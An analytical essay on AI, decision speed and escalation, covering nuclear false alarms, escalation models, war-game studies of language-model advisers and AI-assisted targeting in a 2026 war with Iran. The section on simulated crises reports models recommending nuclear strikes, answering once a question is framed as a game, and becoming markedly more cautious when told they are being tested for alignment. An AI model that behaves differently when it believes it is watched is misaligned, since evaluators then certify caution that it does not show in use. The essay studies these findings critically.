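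Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, nearly woke the president during one of these alarms. Odom called him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back. He did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. One minute before he meant to call Carter, Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launch. Robert Gates, who had worked on Brzezinski's staff, tells the story in his memoirs and puts the president's time to decide at three to seven minutes. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, puts them on 3 June 1980.

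The alarm of 3 June began with a faulty chip that cost less than 50 cents. NORAD tested its lines to other command posts by constantly sending messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs what followed in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). At about 2:25 a.m., the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within two minutes the duty controller had ordered bomber crews to start their engines. About a minute later, NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything.

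The alarm should have ended there, but the display then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the start, 200 submarine-launched missiles appeared on a screen at the Pentagon. Officers there called a conference and ten minutes later raised it to a higher level, which set off further precautions. Strategic Air Command ended its alert after 33 minutes. Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The false numbers reappeared, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

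Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated both alarms in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Officers told them that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were false, for three reasons. The satellites and radars that sent data directly to the command posts showed no missiles, the numbers changed in a way that no real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different numbers.

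Engineers fixed both faults. NORAD built a separate test centre for $16 million and changed the format of its test messages, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the auditor of the US Congress. Four years later, GAO found that false events were still occurring.

### Petrov's five minutes

In September 1983, three weeks after the Soviet air force had shot down a South Korean airliner, a Soviet warning satellite reported that the United States had launched a missile. The computer then reported four more. The system had already sent an alert to the general staff, and the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, decided in less than five minutes that it was false, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000).

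Petrov had learned that an American attack would be massive, so an alert for only five missiles made no sense to him. He also distrusted the satellites. Radar operators told him they had registered nothing, but his instructions required him to base his decision on the computer readout, as he explained in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*. The strength of the alert made him more suspicious, because he doubted that a target could have passed all of the system's 28 or 29 checks so cleanly. He reported a malfunction. Investigators later traced the alarm to a single satellite, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*.

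The radar evidence was weaker than it sounds. Ground radar would have picked up the missiles only minutes later, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* points out, so it would probably have shown nothing yet even if the attack had been real. Petrov had to rely mostly on his own idea of how a war would begin. He probably did not prevent a nuclear war single-handedly, though, because several headquarters stood between him and any launch, and Soviet forces did not plan to fire on a satellite warning alone.

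### What the alarms show about sensors and hesitation

Independent sensors did more than anything else to end the American alarms, which is a strong argument for having more of them. Faster processing of one sensor's data would only have produced the wrong answer sooner. But waiting for a second sensor takes time. A satellite detects the heat of a launch almost at once, while radar can't detect the missile until it climbs into view. If radar detects it 15 minutes before impact and the order takes 4 minutes, a leader who waits for radar has 11 minutes left. The first 12 of the 23 minutes that fast software allows would therefore pass before anyone could confirm the attack.

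Hesitation also made statistical sense. In the eighteen months to June 1980, NORAD and the other command posts held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America, according to Hart and Goldwater. Four alarms reached the next level, about one every twenty weeks, and none was an attack. In a calm week, when the chance of a real attack might be one in a million, such an alarm is almost certainly false, but in a crisis week when that chance is one in twenty, it is about as likely to be true as false.

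Suppose better sensors then make false alarms ten times rarer. In the same crisis week, about ten alarms out of eleven would be real, so an officer who received a false one would have much less reason to doubt it. Rarer false alarms still reduce the danger as long as officers keep checking each alarm. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these incidents, thinks officers might have launched the bombers or done worse if the same alarms had come during serious tension.

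Hart and Goldwater concluded that the warning system as a whole had worked, because people had correctly judged the bad data and prevented any irrevocable action. Podvig is less reassured and asks why officers called one conference and then a bigger one if everyone knew the numbers were false. They were following checklists that did not cover what to do when they distrusted the machine. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off 11 minutes after NORAD had judged the information false. Podvig concludes that keeping a person in the loop guarantees little by itself.

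He also asks what would have happened if the screen had shown an AI program's assessment instead of a number. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there knew how the program had reached its answer. Modern software could remove two of the three clues that officers relied on in 1980. A system that combines all the data into one consistent picture and sends it to every command post would not show random numbers, or different numbers in different places. The test data of November 1979 were convincing because they had this kind of consistency.

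These alarms did not spread to the other side. After the first major one, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent Carter a message calling such errors "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980 reporters asked the Pentagon what would happen if Soviet officers saw the American alert on their own warning systems and reacted to it. An official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

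### Two systems that answer each other

Suppose, in a simple model, that each side answers every attack with *g* times the force it received, and that an officer needs an hour to review a reply. The officer can review every reply before it goes out if each takes six hours to prepare, but if the systems reply every five minutes, 12 will go out before the officer finishes the first review.

If each reply is 20 per cent stronger than the last (*g* = 1.2), the force grows to about 8.9 times its starting level in that hour. If each reply is 20 per cent weaker (*g* = 0.8), it falls to about 7 per cent of that level.

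| *g* | Force after 1 reply | After 12 replies (one hour) | After 24 replies (two hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 54 | 29 |
| 1.05 | 105 | 180 | 323 |
| 1.2 | 120 | 892 | 7,950 |

The table starts from a first attack with a force of 100. With the six-hour cycle, 12 replies would take three days and lead to the same numbers, but an officer could step in before each one. Replying faster therefore makes a fight grow or die out sooner without changing which of the two happens, and it removes the chance to correct a bad trend.

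Neither side has to want escalation for *g* to exceed 1. Suppose each side intends to match the force used against it but overestimates that force by 10 per cent, perhaps because it sees all of its own losses and only some of the enemy's. Then *g* is 1.1 and the force used triples within the hour. Accurate damage assessment would bring *g* back to 1, so removing this kind of fog matters more at high speed.

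One side can also calm the exchange alone if it holds back enough. If A answers with 1.2 times the force it receives and B with 0.8 times, each pair of replies multiplies the force by 0.96, and the force falls by about a fifth in an hour. If B answers with 0.9 times, the force grows by more than half in the same hour. To reduce the force while A stays at 1.2, B has to answer with less than five-sixths of what it receives, which may be hard to defend at home.

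Real forces run out of missiles and targets, so this kind of growth can't last long. Five-minute cycles are plausible only for a few kinds of action, such as air defence, jamming, cyberattacks and drones already in the air. The model's most serious weakness is that nobody knows *g* in advance. Even a government that understands its own system has not seen how it will interact with an enemy's, which was built in secret. Assaad and Williams (2026) argue in *Technology and tactics* that realistic tests of AI systems in this field may be impossible until leaders have made their decisions and are living with the results.

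### Correcting on old information

Slowness can also make a conflict unstable, as engineers know from control theory, the study of how systems correct themselves. Suppose a government has no brigades on a border and wants to match its rival's 10. Each morning it sends as many brigades as are missing according to its latest report. If the reports are up to date, it sends 10 on the first day and stops.

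Now suppose the reports arrive a day late. On the second morning the report still shows no brigades at the border, so the government sends another 10 and has 20. On the third morning the report shows 10, and it does nothing. On the fourth and fifth mornings the reports show 20, so it withdraws 10 each time and ends with none. Two days later the build-up begins again. The number swings between 0 and 20 as long as the government follows the rule, although it only wanted 10. Its rival sees a force twice the size of its own appear in two days and may well respond.

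Faster reports would fix this, which is a real argument for removing friction. The government could also fix it without faster reports by making smaller adjustments. If it sends or withdraws only half the apparent difference each day, the force peaks between 12 and 13 brigades and then settles close to 10.

The danger comes from acting before learning the results of earlier actions. The Americans avoided it in October 1962 because they had not yet attacked when Khrushchev's letter arrived. A force that can strike every five minutes but learns the results only once an hour will launch 12 strikes based on the same outdated information. AI reduces this danger if it speeds up the assessment of strikes as much as the strikes themselves. So far it has saved more time in finding targets than in assessing strikes.

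### The Flash Crash

Writers who fear a war at this speed usually compare it to the stock market on 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes. At one point the Dow Jones index was down about 9 per cent. Roughly a trillion dollars of value disappeared, and most of it returned almost as quickly. A large automated sale of futures contracts set off the fall, and high-frequency trading programs then rapidly sold the contracts back and forth.

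The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by an army officer, a mathematician and a former bond trader, treats this as a warning for armed forces. Selling when prices fall is sensible for one trader, but when everyone does it the fall becomes a crash. In the same way, military software built to win the next engagement may escalate each time and end in a war that neither side wanted. People also made the 2010 fall worse, because many investors sold in alarm.

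The comparison fails in some important ways. Trading in the main futures market stopped automatically for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. No authority can halt two opposing armies in this way, as the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law acknowledges, so any wartime circuit breaker would need an agreement between enemies. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of the strangest trades afterwards, but the sinking of a ship can't be undone. Finally, low prices attract buyers, which helps stop a market's fall, whereas a weakened enemy may attract another attack.

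The crash is good evidence that interacting programs can do something nobody intended. The trading programs had been running against each other every day, in a regulated market with good records, and they still surprised their owners. Opposing military systems may first interact in a crisis. Some differences make war look safer, since a missile battery has to reload and its missiles take time to fly, while a trading program needs only data and money. The crash doesn't show how often unintended interactions would happen in a war, or how far they would go before commanders switched the systems off.

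### War games

War games are the closest thing to an experiment on this question. In 2020 Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND published a game about deterrence between forces with AI and autonomous systems. According to Assaad and Williams, the machines interpreted human deterrence signals poorly, which made escalation more likely. Commanders often signal by holding back, such as by stopping a warship just short of a disputed line. Another officer may understand the gesture, but a program that tracks only positions and weapons will record a warship near the line.

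That result is dated, because the players in 2020 had to imagine how such machines would behave, before language models could read a diplomatic note. A newer program might recognise the gesture and still misjudge what it meant. A single game also cannot show how likely a danger is, though it can reveal one that planners had missed.

The 2023 CSIS exercises could not test what happens when events move too fast for discussion, because the players made decisions without AI and had time to talk in each round. Many newer games use language models as advisers or players. These games provide a good deal of evidence about what the models recommend, but much less about how two automated forces would react to each other within seconds.

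### Whether speed will make leaders reckless or careful

James Johnson expects AI to increase inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately but doesn't expect the other to see the act as escalatory. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, starts from three causes that the political scientist Barry Posen identified during the Cold War: states frighten each other with weapons they consider defensive, the fog of war hides what an attack was meant to do, and armies prefer to attack early. Johnson thinks AI makes all three worse.

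Speed matters most to the first of these causes, in which each side's reaction frightens the other. When the exchange moves faster, leaders have less time and fewer options for calming it. Johnson applies this to a war between the United States and China. China keeps some of its nuclear and conventional missile forces mixed together, so Beijing could mistake a conventional attack on a command centre for the start of a strike on its nuclear forces. This danger exists even if American software is less capable than the Chinese fear, and Johnson notes that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, sometimes on the basis of outdated figures.

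Johnson also expects more fog, because leaders will have too much information to check and some of it will be false. In 2018 people in Hawaii received a mistaken alert that a ballistic missile was on its way, and an enemy could fake such an alert. His main example is the India–Pakistan crisis of 2019, when doctored images spread on social media and fed calls for retaliation. This example is weak, because the suicide bombing in Kashmir would have caused such calls anyway. He admits that nobody knows how these techniques would work in a nuclear crisis.

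Other scholars expect the risks of AI to make leaders more careful. Horowitz argues that armed forces want weapons that work and distrust software they cannot fully test, and that leaders dislike giving up control over escalation, especially when it involves nuclear weapons. On this view, a government will let software help find missiles long before it lets software decide what to do about them. Even Johnson, in a shorter article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, suggests that AI could make nuclear command networks safer by finding their weaknesses before an enemy does.

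Horowitz does not think caution is guaranteed. He expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and only later about as much as it deserves. The first stage is the most dangerous for a warning centre. He cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people followed an automated aid even when reliable instruments and their own training contradicted it. An officer who behaved that way in 1983 would have confirmed the report of five missiles.

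Too little trust can also do harm. Union generals in the American Civil War kept their soldiers using muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available. A warning officer who ignores a good program may miss its correct finding that an alarm is false. Horowitz still thinks a little too much doubt might be useful in missile warning, because it guards against too much trust.

Johnson and Horowitz disagree less than they seem to. Horowitz's reasons for caution are strongest for nuclear launch, where a mistake would be catastrophic and a government gains little from being a minute faster. They are weaker for air defence, drones and cyberattacks, where being slower than the enemy can mean losing. Horowitz himself worries that fast conventional wars could push governments towards launching on warning. A leader who keeps AI out of every nuclear decision may still have less time to decide because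 an enemy's conventional forces have become faster.

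## What AI advisers recommend in simulated crises

Leaders who would never let software launch a missile may still ask an AI model for advice. The advice models give in real crises will probably stay secret for years, so researchers place models in simulated crises and record what they choose.

### How the experiments work

Researchers write a scenario, such as a standoff at sea, and give a language model the role of a leader or an adviser. They give the model a list of actions to choose from, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, and they rank or score the actions by severity. A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and researchers repeat each test to measure how often each answer appears. In some experiments the model answers a single question. In others it plays one side for many turns against another model or a copy of itself,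 and each choice changes what the other side faces next.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had a single model control eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation chose from 27 actions, and a separate model described the consequences. All five models tested showed some escalation, most of them even when the story began without a conflict. The nations built up arms against each other and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

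The policy brief *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) points out that the model that made the most violent and erratic choices was the only one not trained with human feedback, a method that rewards answers people rate highly. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models.

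### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had more nuclear warheads (1,944 to 347) but fewer army divisions (16 to 140).

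On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

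At least one side made nuclear signals, such as moving weapons forward, in every game, and both did in 95 per cent. At least one model reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike in 95 per cent of games, and at least one threatened to attack the enemy's cities in 76 per cent. The figure for tactical strikes may be slightly too high because Payne counted every action at or above that level, including two that only threaten cities. Three times, a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

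| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached the level of nuclear use | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | None |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

The win counts exclude games that models played against themselves. Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. Nine games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns, and in these GPT-5.2 usually held back and lost to both rivals. When it played itself, neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The other 12 games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the one that held more territory won. GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in every one of these it played. It was behind on the last turn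 of a contest over mining rights and ordered a nuclear strike because "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Gemini had learned from earlier turns to treat GPT-5.2's threats as bluffs, and twice it forecast restraint just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it.

Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model took any of them in about 650 choices. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times. Nuclear pressure rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents reduced their level of force after about a quarter of all nuclear-level actions. The rate was 14 or 18 per cent after actions at the level of nuclear use, depending on which of Payne's two counts one uses.

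Payne also concluded that trust can speed up a conflict, because two copies of Claude that rated each other as highly credible used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. The evidence is thin, since two copies of GPT-5.2 trusted each other just as much and played 40 quiet turns, while two copies of Gemini that distrusted each other used nuclear weapons on the first turn.

Payne also built friction into the game. Any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming a more severe one, and only the side that took the action knew it was an accident. If the chance is 10 per cent, a game with 20 such actions has an 88 per cent chance of at least one accident. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice by accident. In one of those accidents GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, and in the other it had chosen tactical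 strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

The accidents in Payne's game support the view that friction makes a crisis harder to control, but they could only make an action more severe. Real breakdowns also hold up orders and prevent missile launches. The game left out this kind of friction, which can delay a war.

### Lowering the score

Elbaum and Panter (2025) thought the alarm about such results was premature. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, they reran the game that Rivera's team had designed, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They expected it to be harder to restrain than the models officials would use. They changed only what a user without technical skills could change, and played ten games with each version.

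One change adjusted the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are. The others added fewer than 50 words to the prompt. Scores for actions ranged from −2, for moves such as opening peace talks, to 60, for a nuclear attack.

| Version | Average escalation score per nation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
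| Temperature close to 0 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Added summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Added instruction to weigh aims against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Added instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Lowering a model's temperature makes rare extreme answers rarer and its most likely answer even more likely. Suppose a model picks "wait" 70 per cent of the time, "send ships" 25 per cent and "strike" 5 per cent. Halving the temperature squares these chances and rescales them to add up to 100 per cent, which gives about 88, 11 and 0.5 per cent. But if the model had only two answers, with "strike" at 60 per cent and "wait" at 40, the same change would raise the chance of a strike to 69 per cent.

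The instruction to think about de-escalation had the largest effect, and no nation used nuclear weapons in those games. Telling the model what researchers know about escalation had much less effect. Elbaum and Panter concluded that governments need not restrict such models yet. They acknowledge that they tested only one model and did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims. The result mainly shows that the model follows instructions, and officers who wanted a strike could instruct it to favor escalation.

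### Models and human players

Whether a model is too ready to escalate depends partly on what people would do in its place. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford University, and her colleagues had 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, play a war game about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The teams first advised the president on when American ships could fire and how to use a new AI weapon. They then learned that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and recommended what to do next. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played the same game by simulating whole teams.

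In *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for eight. The models were more likely than the experts to let the AI weapon fire or select targets by itself. After the misfire there was no clear pattern. When the models chose actions without first writing out a discussion, they were less aggressive than the experts. The scoring is debatable because it counted gathering foreign intelligence as an aggressive act.

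The simulated teams differed most clearly from the human ones in how they argued. Their advisers made short statements and almost always agreed, in what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Telling the models that the advisers were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change their choices. Kennedy's advisers openly disagreed during the Cuban missile crisis, but a leader who asked one of these models to simulate such a debate would have seen almost no disagreement.

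Schneider has criticized the models more strongly. "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay," she told Politico, according to The Decoder, referring to an American general known for his aggressive stance on nuclear weapons. She said the models seemed to understand escalation but not de-escalation, and that her team did not really know why. Her own comparison of the models with the experts supports a weaker claim, at least for the two older models.

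In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six newer models with students in four training simulations, including crises over Taiwan and the Arctic. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round. In the second round they matched 16 to 33 per cent of the time, about as often as random guessing would (17 to 33 per cent, given three to six options per decision). Models and students both chose more severe actions as the crises went on, but the models explained theirs mostly in terms of stability and cooperation, so a leader who read only the explanations could miss the escalation.

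Human players do not always hold back, either. Proud Prophet, an American war game in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, according to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025). The result shocked the participants and helped turn American policy away from the idea that a nuclear war could be controlled. Computer players would not have that reaction. Lamparth and colleagues note that when the American military first tried replacing human players with computer models, play became more "rational" and nuclear use more common.

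### The same question asked again

Three studies from the second half of 2026 show how much a model's advice depends on the question. The largest, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models five times each, shuffling the order of the options. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, and chose actual use in less than 2 per cent.

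Jensen and colleagues' result looks far milder than Payne's partly because Payne's percentages are for whole games rather than individual choices. A model that chooses nuclear use in 2 per cent of its answers would do so at least once in about 45 per cent of games with 30 choices. One of Payne's counts lists 28 choices at the level of nuclear use that were followed by another turn. At most 42 more can have come on final turns, so between 4 and 11 per cent of his models' choices reached that level, which is still several times the rate that Jensen and colleagues found.

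All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. Models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies. Adding sentences about a danger to the state's survival and a nuclear strike raised the rate by at most eight percentage points.

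In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a country that could destroy a non-nuclear rival with its nuclear weapons without risk of retaliation. Touchent told the models that the country's leaders expected to win. Five of the models recommended a nuclear strike in most runs, even when the country was already winning comfortably. In that situation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a strike in 40 per cent of runs when the prompt was in English, and never when it was in Japanese.

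Touchent then added an instruction to write out all reasoning in a given language. With an English prompt, the launch rate rose from 40 to 93 per cent when the model reasoned in English, but was 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. In the original English runs, the model launched in one of the 13 cases in which it mentioned moral considerations in its reasoning, and in 11 of the 17 in which it did not. Asking a model to think before it answers therefore does not reliably make it more cautious, although such instructions reduced escalation in Elbaum and Panter's game.

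Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, some of them from mid-2026, how willing they would be as a country's leader to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3, and every model became less willing, when the prompt began with a sentence saying the model was being tested for alignment with human values. The chance of success was the most important factor for 17 of the models without that sentence, but civilian deaths were the most important for 12 when it was included. A military that openly tests a model for caution may therefore buy one that is less cautious in use than it was in the test.

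### Objections to the games

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie (2026), who both work on war games, argue that people misread these experiments. They write that war games are a way to study human judgment under pressure, and that much of their value lies in the discussion afterwards, when players explain their choices. Nobody designed them to find the best strategy or to predict a war. Games between language models therefore produce evidence about language models, and Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to treat them as a guide to how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

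This is a good reason not to read Payne's 95 per cent as a forecast. It matters less for judging an AI adviser, because a government needs to know how the model itself behaves. Panda and Reddie would rather use models to write scenarios, suggest how an enemy might respond, and analyse notes from games with human players.

They also suggest why models escalate. The published literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with little about accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. Models learn from the public statements. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on different texts.

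The rules of the games also cause some of the escalation. In Payne's game the more forceful side gained territory, and a side could win by striking on the last turn, before the other could reply. Civilian deaths did not count against the winner. The scenarios described backing down as a sign of weakness, and one included the line "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". It is not surprising, then, that no model made a concession. But the rules alone cannot explain why the models behaved so differently from one another. The rules also rewarded force in the games without a deadline, yet GPT-5.2 held back in those games and lost.

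Fixed lists of options also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to some of their escalation questions, models chose it 19 per cent of the time. Across all the topics, the alternatives they proposed mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. Real diplomacy consists largely of such combinations, such as the blockade of Cuba together with private messages.

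Critics also point out that nobody dies in a game. This objection is stronger for human players, who would be far more afraid in a real crisis, than for models, which have nothing to lose in either case. But a model's answers may still depend on whether the prompt describes a game. Touchent found that several models refused to say whether to launch a nuclear strike when asked directly, but answered when the same decision was presented as a move in a board game. Game results may therefore overstate how readily a model would answer a real leader who asked directly.

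### An adviser without dread

Language models have none of the timidity that Clausewitz thought helped restrain war, but they sometimes showed restraint in the experiments. In Jensen's scenarios Gemini advised against any escalation 58 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.2 held back in Payne's long games even while it was losing. However, this restraint was easy to remove. A deadline, another language or one added sentence changed the models' advice, probably more than it would have changed a careful human adviser's, although only a few of the studies included people for comparison.

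The effect of deadlines matters most for control. GPT-5.2 stopped holding back when there was no later turn in which to recover. A leader facing incoming missiles is in much the same position and would have the least time to check the advice. A staff that had tested the model only in slow exercises would not expect the change.

None of these studies measured what a leader does after reading a model's advice. People may ignore a reckless recommendation or accept it through automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a survey experiment in which 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point were less prone to this bias than the general public. The games between two models provide even less evidence about how leaders would respond, because they included no people who could refuse a recommendation.

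A staff can see some of a model's uncertainty by asking the same question more than once. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, a staff that asks once will probably not see that answer, and if it does, it will see no other. A staff that asks five times has about a two in three chance of seeing it at least once, alongside answers that contradict it and give the staff a reason to hesitate. But consistent advice is not necessarily safe. In Jensen's escalation scenarios, Gemini gave the most consistent answers of the eight models and also chose nuclear use most often.

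## How much human review remains when targeting is fast

Armed forces already use language models in war, mainly to help find targets. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American commanders used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system from the software company Palantir that ran partly on Anthropic's model Claude. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), the American headquarters for the Middle East, said in a video in March that people would always decide what to shoot and when. According to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), he also said that AI tools could turn work that once took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". A person can still make the final decision but have too little time or information to make it well.

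### From sensor to strike and back

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project that used computer vision to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. It now covers most of the command cycle, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), which draws partly on a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer.

Suppose Iran moves an air-defence radar to a new site. Maven collects the radar's signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications, and combines them into a single picture of the battlefield. Stanley said commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems. Maven then proposes the radar as a target, gives its coordinates and ranks it by importance. Officers can also ask for a list of one kind of target, such as missile batteries or senior commanders. Next, Maven identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike and suggests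 a weapon and a direction of attack. A person approves, and the order goes out from the same screen. After the strike, Maven reviews the damage reports and produces a new list, all within minutes.

Legal advisers are supposed to review each target, and a three-star commander usually approves it, whether software or an analyst proposed it, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Sensitive targets can go to someone more senior. But the reviewers depend heavily on what the system shows them. They can reject a target it proposes, but they are unlikely to notice when it lacks a relevant fact.

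Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that in 2022 an American army corps using Maven needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. If the 20 handle as many targets in the same hours, each target gets a hundredth of the labour. Much of the labour saved was presumably work such as copying coordinates between systems, which adds nothing to a review. But some of the 2,000 may also have been in a position to notice mistakes.

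### One target every 86 seconds

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. These figures exclude Israel's strikes. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but people could still have checked them because a headquarters can review many targets at once. If 20 teams had worked in parallel around the clock, each would have had about 29 minutes per target.

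| Targets | When the teams review them | One target every | Time per target with 20 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | During the first 24 hours | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 13,000 | During the 38 days | 4 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 1,000 | In the 30 days before, 12 hours a day | 22 minutes | 7 hours |

The number of teams is an assumption, and the last row shows how much the result depends on when staff reviewed the targets. A staff that had finished its reviews before the war could strike 1,000 targets in a day without rushing any review, so the pace of the strikes does not show how long anyone spent on a target.

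Review of each proposal could also have been much shorter than the table suggests. If the teams rejected nine proposals for every one they approved, the 29 minutes covered ten proposals, at less than three minutes each. If they rejected almost none, either the proposals were excellent or the review was a formality.

The Pentagon has not published the figures that would settle this: how many targets were ready before the war, how many people reviewed them, how long they took and how many they turned down. The Israeli military has said the two countries spent "thousands of hours" building their lists, but the lists held thousands of targets, so each may have received only an hour or two. The Post's sources said planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the attack. Three people who know the vetting process told the newspaper that, given the speed and scale of the campaign,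 older targets may not have been rechecked.

### The school in Minab

In the first hours of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, as parents were hurrying to collect their children. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported at least 165 deaths. Later counts range from 156 to 182, with the highest from Iranian state media, which reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 adults. Members of the US Congress have cited 175 deaths, including about 120 children.

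The building had once belonged to the naval base next door. Satellite images show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015, and that it had its own entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore reported in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* that CENTCOM had produced the coordinates from old information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. The DIA keeps the main target database, in which every entry has a number and an agency responsible for updating it.

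An analyst noted in 2019 that the site now looked like a school, according to press reports summarised in a letter from 25 senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The analyst recorded this in an intelligence tool that was not connected to the target database. Staff looked at the site several more times in later years, but nobody corrected the database entry.

The platform on which staff developed targets also had alerts telling them to verify old intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Sources cited in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said that senior commanders bypassed warnings that information on possible targets was severely out of date. They did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

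If these reports are right, friction contributed to the deaths, and so did removing it. Unconnected databases, an ordinary kind of friction, kept a correct observation from the people who needed it for almost seven years. Better data fusion might have saved the children. The warnings were a useful kind of friction because they gave commanders a reason to stop and check, but commanders removed them to save time. The rush is hard to blame on the enemy's speed, since the United States chose when to start the war and had spent weeks planning it.

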